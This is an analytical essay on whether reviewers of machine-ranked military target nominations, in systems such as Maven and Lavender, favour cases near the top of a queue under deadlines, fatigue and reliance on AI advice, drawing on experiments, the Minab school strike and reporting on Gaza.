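The second reviewer follows the file. By Bayes' theorem, if the file looks convincing, the chance that the nomination is valid is 97 percent in first place and 86 percent in tenth, both high enough to approve. If the file looks weak, the chances are 69 and 27 percent, both too low. The third reviewer reads so unreliably that the file can't change the decision. In first place, the chance of validity is 93 percent after a convincing file and 86 percent after a weak one, so this reviewer approves every nomination ranked there. In tenth place, it is at most 69 percent, so they approve none.

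None of the third reviewer's 100-point gap comes from faulty reasoning, although simple subtraction would count 70 points of it as bias. A fairer benchmark under a deadline is therefore the gap of a reviewer who makes the best use of what they have time to read. This benchmark matters for assigning blame, but it does not make the outcome good. Of every 100 nominations in first place, the third reviewer approves 10 invalid ones, compared with 2 for the second.

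A deadline can also produce real bias. Suppose a reviewer could read files correctly 80 percent of the time even in eighteen seconds, but stops trying because the ranking looks reliable. That reviewer ends up with the same 100-point gap, and 82 of those points are bias. The two reviewers' approval records would look identical. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure how well people can read a file in eighteen seconds without a ranking.

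### Sick aliens and a clock

The experiments on AI advice under time pressure come closest to that measurement, but none of those below moved cases up or down a ranked list. Participants judged cases with a recommendation or other automated help, and the researchers varied the help, the time allowed or both.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien using a list of symptoms and rules. The best medicine earned one point and a second-best one earned half. The AI suggested the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time, so on its own it would have earned 70 percent of the possible points.

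In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers and some without. The timers showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer. "Bad suggestion" in the table means a wrong or second-best medicine.

| Help from the AI | Timer | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Gave the same answer as a bad suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
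| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Suggestion first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Suggestion first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, then suggestion | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, then suggestion | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without help, people scored 4 points below the AI when untimed and 19 points below it when timed. They therefore had much better reason to rely on it under time pressure, and they did. The share of bad suggestions that people matched was 18 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first, a difference of about three standard errors.

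People who saw the suggestion first lost only 3 points of accuracy under the timer and worked almost twice as fast. At those speeds, a person would earn about 12 points in 20 minutes without the timer and about 22 with it. The timer is therefore worthwhile in a game, but if each puzzle were a decision about whom to attack, the number of wrong answers would matter more than the score.

People can also match a bad suggestion without being biased. Anyone who sensibly follows an aid that is often right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Some people would have chosen the bad answer without the aid, and the timer made this more likely by lowering unaided accuracy. A second-best medicine was also easy to confirm as acceptable, so a person who checked it and moved on was satisficing more than blindly trusting the machine.

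Differences between people are better evidence of bias. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants in half by how often they matched bad suggestions. Under the timer, only the half who matched them less often scored higher than the AI alone, so the other half gained nothing from thinking about the puzzles themselves. How often people matched bad suggestions in the first ten minutes also predicted how often they did so in the next ten.

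An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase in reliance under time pressure. When the suggestion came first, people matched 51 percent of bad suggestions without a timer and 56 percent with one. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and those who had already worked against the clock tended to keep hurrying after it was removed, which weakened the comparison. Reviewers may likewise keep hurrying after a busy period ends.

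### When the advice arrives

Time pressure does not always increase reliance on AI advice, and the timing of the advice seems to matter. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They followed the suggestion more often when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of changing how long they could look at the problem beforehand varied by task. A person who already has an answer needs time to change it, so a deadline at that point makes them more likely to keep it.

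In a ranked queue, reviewers see the machine's assessment before they open a file, which is more like Swaroop and colleagues' suggestion-first condition. Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment would make the process more like Cao and colleagues' procedure. Swaroop and colleagues found some evidence that this would help the people who rely on the AI most. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those people scored 55 percent when the suggestion came first and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The comparison was exploratory, and answering first took longer.

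Earlier research on time pressure and automated advice can easily be read in opposite ways. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, with or without an automated aid. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, stress that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite the same experiment as a case in which time pressure reduced reliance. Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft, in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

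Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance averaged 0.48 without the limit and 0.54 with it, a significant difference.

Neither figure is obviously too high. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, and that people usually move only about 30 percent of the way. The AI also improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm from the time limit.

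In 19 of 280 estimates without the time limit, and in 19 of 280 with it, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion from the AI. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent, though with so few cases a moderate change in frequency could easily have gone unnoticed. Some experts may also have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI, since the estimates were two weeks apart and people don't always give the same answer twice.

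### When people trust the machine too little

Some experiments found that a deadline made people's reliance more appropriate. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that people searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they had less time, and their overall performance benefited when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises the earlier finding behind this. Operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while those in a hurry followed it and did at least as well. By the definition above, the unhurried operators had a negative bias and the deadline removed it.

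People can use automation more without changing how they think about a problem. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions in a simulated strike-planning task, and tightened the schedule towards the end. People then used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

Researchers now often treat the link between time pressure and reliance as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools, cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. It then compares people who had one hour for a coding task with people who had four, because a valid measure should show more reliance in the one-hour group. This design assumes the link and so cannot test it. The seven studies include those by Swaroop and colleagues and by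 Rosbach and colleagues, whose results are less uniform than the citation suggests.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

People also differ in how well they judge an aid's reliability. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants, the same idea as the excess in approval rates. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

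Holding other characteristics constant, the predicted chance of switching answers after advice from an AI was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It rose to 25 percent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. To explain this, Horowitz and Kahn argue that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot understand its limits. The study didn't assign people their background in AI, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between them. The rates include switches to both right and wrong answers, so a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

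Confidence in the task mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time. This difference is appropriate, because people who are bad at a task have more to gain from advice.

The experiment does not isolate time pressure. In the five harder rounds, people had 7 seconds instead of 10 to identify each aircraft and more of it was hidden, and these rounds always came after the five easier ones. Switching after AI advice was about 3.5 points more common in the harder rounds, but the shorter time, the worse picture or fatigue could each explain the difference.

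Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of cases and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the figures were about 8 and 18 percent.

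The cadets may have resisted bad advice because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But they also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and volunteered for course credit. Officers with years of service, or the enlisted soldiers who work alongside them, could behave differently.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. The figure probably overstates distrust. Each group's number of cases is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45 percent seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

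### Four seconds to decide on an attack

Salatino and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to a decision about force. They asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack, with either 4 or 15 seconds per scenario, and with or without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, in 2 percent of those where it clearly wasn't, and in 60 percent of those where a military gain came with a high risk to civilians or infrastructure.

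The type of scenario was the only factor reported to affect these decisions. The researchers had expected people to rely more on the AI under the shorter time limit, but the attack rates don't show this. However, the overall attack rate could stay the same even if people relied more on the AI, because following it could lead them to attack wrongly in some cases and hold back wrongly in others. With 36 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

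Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions with the AI and under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. These drops are small, but accountability reduced order effects in several earlier experiments. If deadlines and machine advice both make reviewers feel less responsible, they may weaken one of the better protections against primacy.

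In all of these advice experiments, people at least saw the cases the machine got wrong, but a reviewer who runs out of time never sees a valid nomination that the software ranked too low.

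## How targeting cells review machine-ranked nominations

Whether reviewers have time to reach the bottom of a queue depends on how many nominations they receive, how many people share the work, and whether they use a queue at all. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using computers to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it to draw on 179 data sources.

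Much about the system remains secret. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews and a visit to an exercise but omits details of how troops use the software because it is in operational service. Most other accounts come from officials, Palantir and journalists, and they differ most on who ranks the nominations.

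### From detection to strike

The table shows how a nomination moves through an American targeting cell. It combines the accounts by CSIS and Probasco with Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the tool used to manage targets.

| Step | What people do | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Analysts check the label | Marks possible targets in images and video |
| Development | Staff identify and locate the object and check that they may lawfully attack it | Gathers the intelligence in one file and links to the no-strike list |
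| Ordering | Staff set priorities | Sorts targets (accounts differ on whether it also ranks them) |
| Approval | The chain of command approves or rejects | Passes on the request and logs changes |
| Weapon pairing | An operator chooses a weapon | Proposes and ranks the options |
| Strike and assessment | A unit fires, and analysts examine the damage | Sends the order and stores the assessment |

Analysts have many errors to catch at the first step. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather in 2024 and 30 percent of the time in snow. CSIS reports that the system as a whole has improved dramatically since then, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

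The US Army's Field Artillery Professional Bulletin lists the posts in a target production cell, which prepares targets for a large headquarters. A major or lieutenant colonel manages the process and recommends targets for the joint priority list. A captain supports this work, and a warrant officer oversees collateral damage estimates and the choice of weapons. But Sorrell, in the same journal, notes that neither Army nor joint publications formally define these cells, so the division of labour may vary between headquarters.

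Planned air strikes follow a slower routine. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour cycle in which staff collect and prioritize nominations between 60 and 36 hours before the strikes. The list then closes, and planners match the targets to weapons and aircraft and write the orders for a day of flying. According to Defense One (2026), Central Command's strategy and plans staff turn a database of targets into a war plan, which the operations staff use to write the orders. Targets found too late for the cycle go through a faster process, for which commanders hold only a few aircraft in reserve.

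In recent practice, staff have mostly worked on the priority list in Excel and PowerPoint, and different commands often hold different versions. If one office moves a target to the no-strike list, another may keep working from an old copy that still lists it. A ranked queue can therefore be a spreadsheet that several offices have negotiated over a day. Several reviewers may check a nomination on such a list before anyone attacks the target, whereas a moving vehicle may get a single review lasting minutes.

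### Who puts the targets in order

Palantir's Target Workbench resembles a Kanban board, a display with a column for each stage of work and a card for each item. Users with the right permissions can sort and group the targets and set up the columns. Palantir promises to help users prioritize targets, but does not say whether a person or a program assigns the priority.

The brochure mentions a link to the "HPTL", the high-payoff target list, in which Army commanders rank the kinds of enemy targets whose loss would most help their plans. If the board follows that list, every air defence radar might come above every supply truck, but the list would not determine which of forty radars comes first.

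Published accounts differ on whether people or software rank the targets. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, summarizing a WIRED excerpt from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that operators approve or disapprove targets in the Workbench and "sequence them by priority". Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, but does not attribute this to an official or a document. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, also says Maven's AI prioritizes targets but does not explain how.

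These accounts could all be true if a commander asks the software for a ranking and an operator then rearranges it. The software may also have changed since Klare described it, because the Pentagon has told its contractors to remove Claude from their military products. Anthropic has challenged that decision in court.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer better evidence that software has some part in the ordering, because both of CSET's studies draw on direct access to the system. They credit Maven with speeding up the development and prioritization of targets for Army artillery. As a general example of what such systems do, they describe a display that shows an artillery officer the likely threats and their priority for engagement. But software can speed up prioritization just by letting people sort a list faster.

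The clearest public description of a machine ranking is of weapons. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike, and Pentagon demonstrations show users comparing these options by distance, fuel and time to strike. An operator who picks the first option on the list could be showing a primacy effect, but by then someone has already chosen the target.

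Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a news item in The Yeshiva World based on Bloomberg's reporting. Their denial does not cover ranking, and a low enough rank can have the same effect as removal.

People can also change the order late in the process. The U.S. Army's *Fighting the Enemy Not the Plan* describes an exercise in which III Armored Corps set up a staff board to update targets within the 24-hour air orders cycle. A reviewer's list may therefore reflect a commander's priorities, a program's score, an operator's sorting and changes made at a late meeting. No public source states which order a reviewer first sees in the Workbench.

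### What the reviewer sees

A nomination can appear on a map, on a board or as an alert, and only the board has an obvious top. On the map, potential targets in live video appear in yellow boxes. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, wanted users to be able to click on a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Someone using such a map might start with the middle of the screen, the biggest cluster or the place they were already watching.

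What people see on the board depends on their role. An imagery analyst, for example, sees only the relevant columns, such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". Each target has a location, a profile and a record of changes, and users can attach photographs, documents and detections. The board can also warn users that intelligence is getting old. An authorized user can set which approvals a sensitive target needs.

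Alerts present one case at a time. *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on the military news site Sandboxx, describes a function that notifies users when a target suddenly appears. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes a single detection in 2019, during an American special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat survived but lost an arm, and his two friends died. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

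There was no list in that case, so list order could not have influenced the commander. The order of the evidence might have, since the machine's detection seems to have come before any human impression of the vehicle. But the public account doesn't show what else the commander knew.

For ordinary nominations, the public descriptions do not show whether the approver sees a confidence score, whether the file opens with a summary, or how much of the file fits on the first screen, all of which matter for order effects. A score could help the approver, but it could also mislead them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence.

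The display may also be small. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports trials in which a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on. A photograph, a label and an approve button would fit on a phone screen, but a long file would need a lot of scrolling.

### Targets per day and decisions per hour

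The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The table gives the main published figures on the pace of targeting.

| Figure | What it measures | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck on the first day in Iran | CSIS |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | The White House, cited by Klare |
| 5,000 a day | Targets with computer vision and language models | Intelligence officials, relayed by Hvylya |
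| 1,000 an hour | Decisions the Army hopes a cell will make | Probasco |
| 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff in a targeting cell | Probasco |
| Under a minute instead of 12 hours | Time to pass on targeting data | Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance |

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House total averages about 340 targets a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the average. The much higher figure of 5,000 a day probably describes what the system could process, not what American forces did in Iran.

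None of these figures measures how long anyone spent on a nomination. If ten people had each spent 12 hours reviewing the first day's targets, they would have had about seven minutes for each of 1,000 nominations. If they approved only one in five, they would have had to review 5,000, with less than a minute and a half for each.

Staff may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets long before the war, when there was little hurry. Militaries keep lists of planned targets for this purpose. But Manson points out that other targets were moving or new to the planners, and staff had to deal with those during the fighting. The number of targets struck in a day is therefore a poor guide to how rushed the reviewers were.

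The staffing figures come from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the smaller cell had matched and even exceeded the older one, according to Breaking Defense. These accounts compare an exercise with a war, and they don't define performance or give an error rate, so they don't show whether the smaller cell's decisions were as good.

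Cutting staff a hundredfold, from 2,000 people to 20, need not cut the attention each decision gets by as much. CSIS quotes Cukor as saying that before this technology, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Twenty full-time analysts would then have a third as much time for each decision. However, Cukor's percentages sound like a rough impression, and twenty people could hardly spend all their time on analysis.

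The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is more demanding. It covers decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. If 20 people divided the work equally and did nothing else, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If only five of them had the authority to decide, each would have 18 seconds per decision, the same as a reviewer with an hour to review 200 nominations. Probasco describes 1,000 decisions an hour as a goal Army leaders hope to reach, whereas Sandboxx describes Maven as able to nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Sandboxx's figure is for nominations, which a machine can produce faster than people can decide on them.

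The time needed to pass on targeting data fell from 12 hours to under a minute. This doesn't mean that anyone reads a file faster, but it does remove a wait during which somebody might have had second thoughts or received a correction.

### What human approval means

On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools in the campaign. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said. He added that the tools could turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds. This is the clearest official statement on who decides, and it agrees with Defense Department policy that humans must select all targets. It doesn't cover how long reviewers have, what they see, or how often they reject a nomination.

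Other parts of the process may need very little human action. Rozouvan reports that Palantir's software can connect sensor and weapon automatically once an operator has approved a target. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the United Kingdom, said a human stays involved but the military can choose, within the law, how far to automate targeting. If a military automates everything except the approval, any order effect in that decision directly affects which targets are struck.

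*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn raised the same concern on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. She testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. She also said that AI in Ukraine had compressed some decisions from hours to minutes. Her statements are expert testimony and do not measure how reviewers behave.

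### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an attack hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, most of them children, while a United Nations mission counted 157. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the US military has not officially accepted responsibility. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. According to Defense One, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

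Accounts of the AI's role conflict.

- In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime".
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people. It adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, unless someone had compared new satellite photographs with old ones.
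- Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had joined an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.
- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who listed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this under a headline that goes further than the officials did.
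- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

According to all the accounts, the information was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays press reports of technical flaws in the military's intelligence databases and of a delay in replacing one of them. Even a reviewer who reads a whole file with equal care will approve a strike on a school if the file describes it as a barracks. None of these accounts gives the site's position on a list, so Minab is evidence about the quality of the files and checks, not about primacy.

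According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, so that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. The Yeshiva World does not report whether the new warnings appear at the top of a file or further down.

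### Lavender and the Israeli reply

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published *Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

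According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. Reviewers then spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. One officer said he handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

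Reviewing fifty targets at 20 seconds each would take less than 17 minutes. If the officer's account is right, the short reviews had less to do with an impossible workload than with trust in the system or his superiors' expectations. More time alone would probably not have changed much. At a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be mistakes, and checking the person's sex would catch only a few of them.

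The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found insufficient checking of AI-recommended targets in Gaza, but its summary does not independently confirm the 20-second figure, which rests on anonymous testimony. No official record of review times is public.

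Even in Abraham's account, the score seems to have worked more as a cutoff than as a ranking. The number of people marked depended on where the army set it. Another program tracked the marked people and signalled when one came home, and a strike could follow. The order in which people came up for attack would then have depended partly on who went home first.

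## Whether targeting cells meet the conditions for strong primacy

People in the experiments generally showed the strongest primacy when they were short of time, tired or poorly informed, and when they picked from a list they could see. Some of these conditions describe a targeting cell well. The table rates how well a cell matches each one. The last row adds the type of decision, because a reviewer's job differs from a survey respondent's even under the same pressure.

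| Condition | What the experiments varied | What targeting cells face | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Seconds or minutes per choice, or a fast pace that people chose themselves | Days for planned strikes, minutes for moving targets, reportedly 20 seconds a name in Gaza | Partial |
| Volume and fatigue | Long ballots, an examination beforehand, repeated surveys | Hundreds of targets a day in a major campaign, probably on little sleep | Partial |
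| Knowledge of the individual case | How much people knew or read about the options | Strangers and buildings that reviewers know only from a file, but also targets that staff have followed for years | Close for new cases |
| Motivation and accountability | Dull tasks, and whether people expected to justify their answers | Lives at stake and legal duties, but an uncertain chance that anyone will ask for reasons | Unknown |
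| A visible list | Printed cards, ballots and screens | Boards with a top and a bottom, but also maps and single alerts | Partial |
| Type of decision | Choosing one or a few options | Approving or rejecting every nomination | Poor |

### How much a reviewer can read

Zhang and Conrad counted a survey answer as speeding if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question. Israeli officers said they spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which is enough time to read about 67 words at that rate, or 100 at a typical student's 200 milliseconds per word. A 20-second review of almost any file would therefore count as speeding, and reading that many words at either rate would leave no time to look at a photograph.

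But a reviewer who has seen a thousand files in the same format can skip straight to the date of the last sighting. It is hard to tell whether this comes from practice or weariness, and survey researchers have the same problem. Among people who answered Zhang and Conrad's first invitation, the odds of being a persistent speeder were about a third as high for newer panel members as for longer-standing ones. Zhang and Conrad suggest that the longer-standing members may have already known the recurring questions or been tired of surveys.

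If ten reviewers each had 12 hours to check 1,000 nominations between them, they could spend 7.2 minutes on each one. The table shows how much shorter each check would be if three people had to review every nomination, or if the software produced 5,000 nominations.

| Nominations | People who check each one | Time per check | Words covered at 300 milliseconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.2 minutes | 1,440 |
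| 1,000 | 3 | 2.4 minutes | 480 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 86 seconds | 288 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 29 seconds | 96 |

With a fixed staff, requiring three approvals leaves less time for each check. The figures also assume that reviewers spend the whole shift reviewing. If they spend half of it on other work, those in the bottom row fall to 14 seconds and 48 words.

The time spent on each nomination could also fall steeply down the queue while still averaging 7.2 minutes. A reviewer who has 12 hours for 100 nominations and spends 12 minutes on each of the first fifty has only 2.4 minutes for each of the rest, even without a deadline for any single file.

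The deadline experiments are therefore a close match for a cell working through new nominations in the middle of a campaign, but a poor match for one preparing a list months before a war. More time does not guarantee a better review, though, as the school in Minab was on the American target list for years.

### What the reviewer knows and sees

In the experiment with two invented candidates, the primacy effect was 28 points among people who had read little about them and less than 2 points among those who had read more. A reviewer who reads only the first lines of a stranger's file is in a similar position to the people who had read little.

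Minab is an example of missing knowledge. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. Targeting cells may also have been short of general expertise. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

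Primacy should be weaker when reviewers have wrong information than when they have none. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a building is a naval base already has a settled view, so the building's place in the queue should have little influence on the decision. Cells that depend on old databases could therefore make many serious errors and show hardly any primacy.

Targeting cells also only partly meet the visible-list condition, because only the board has an obvious top. The effect of order also depends on whether all reviewers see the same one. If ten reviewers each sort the same nominations differently, any advantage of first place falls on different nominations for different reviewers, as it does when pollsters shuffle the answers. If they all see one machine ranking, the same nominations get the advantage every time, and a second reviewer may repeat the first one's error.

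### Sleep loss in military staffs

Most American service members say they sleep less than six hours a night, although the Defense Department recommends seven or more. The department's surveys have found this for more than a decade, according to *Military Readiness*, a 2024 report from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

Headquarters staff may sleep even less. *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, by Belenky, Penetar and colleagues, describes 14-day army exercises in the California desert in which squads and crews averaged seven to eight hours of sleep a night, while people at battalion and brigade level averaged little more than four. Junior soldiers improved during the exercise, while their seniors became less effective towards the end. The exercises took place decades ago, and a targeting cell that works in shifts far from the fighting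 could sleep much better than a brigade staff in the field.

Belenky and colleagues estimate that a person's capacity for useful mental work falls by 25 percent for every 24 hours awake. People usually slow down but stay accurate. If ten rested reviewers can check 1,000 nominations properly in a shift, they can check about 750 after a day without sleep. If they all start at the top of the queue, the 250 at the bottom have to wait or get a quicker look. Sleep loss can therefore favour nominations at the top even if reviewers judge each file as well as they would when rested.

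Long hours of work seem to impair checks before they impair calculations. The best evidence comes from a simulation with army fire direction teams, five-man crews who turn a reported target position into aiming data for the guns. Before they send the data, the teams are supposed to check on a map that the position isn't a hospital, school or church. According to Belenky and colleagues, the teams calculated the aiming data accurately throughout 36 hours of work but stopped updating the map after about 24. Early on, when the experimenters called for fire on a hospital, the teams looked at the map and questioned the request, but later they fired without hesitation.

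*Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, the original report on the experiment, by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, found large differences among the four teams. Two teams, which had been told that the simulation might last 86 hours, withdrew after 45 and 48 hours, having made several errors that would have endangered friendly troops. The other two worked for 38 hours, rested for 34 and then worked another 38, and one of these showed little deterioration. The teams that withdrew were also less skilled at the start, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of experience from those of the expected length of the task.

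Banderet and colleagues recorded lapses mostly in work that nobody was demanding at that moment. Sergeants were supposed to tell the guns which prepared target had priority. In most cases where they failed to, the gun crews already had the data and the sergeant needed only to announce a number. The task that all four teams left undone most often was updating the correction factors for prepared targets. It was the only part of the preparation that one man did alone, which gives some support for involving several people in a review.

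A targeting cell has software to keep its map current, so its staff are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way as the artillery teams. But they may still not ask whether the map is right. Checking this resembles the work the artillery teams dropped, because a reviewer can finish the nomination without doing it.

Sleep loss may also make people worse at recognising a moral issue, according to research cited in *Battlefield ethics training*, a paper on ethical scenarios in field exercises. The paper also cites an experiment in which sleep-deprived people took longer over moral decisions but did not make worse ones. A deadline might not allow that extra time.

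Severe sleep loss appears to do more harm than an ordinary night shift. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* compares its modest results with those of an earlier study of military cadets, who slept 2.5 hours a night for five nights and then scored lower on a test of principled moral reasoning. The cadets who scored highest when rested declined the most. Some of that decline would probably have occurred anyway, because people who do unusually well on one test tend to do less well on the next.

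*Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* describes an anonymous survey of 679 soldiers in Afghanistan in which those who slept too little had more accidents and made more mistakes. Soldiers on the hardest missions may both sleep less and have more accidents, so the survey is weak evidence that lack of sleep was the cause. The paper also cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep deprivation to riskier decisions. None of this research varied the order of cases. The results make it plausible that tired reviewers check less, but whether that favours the top of a queue depends on what happens to the files they don't check.

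### Accountability and required checks

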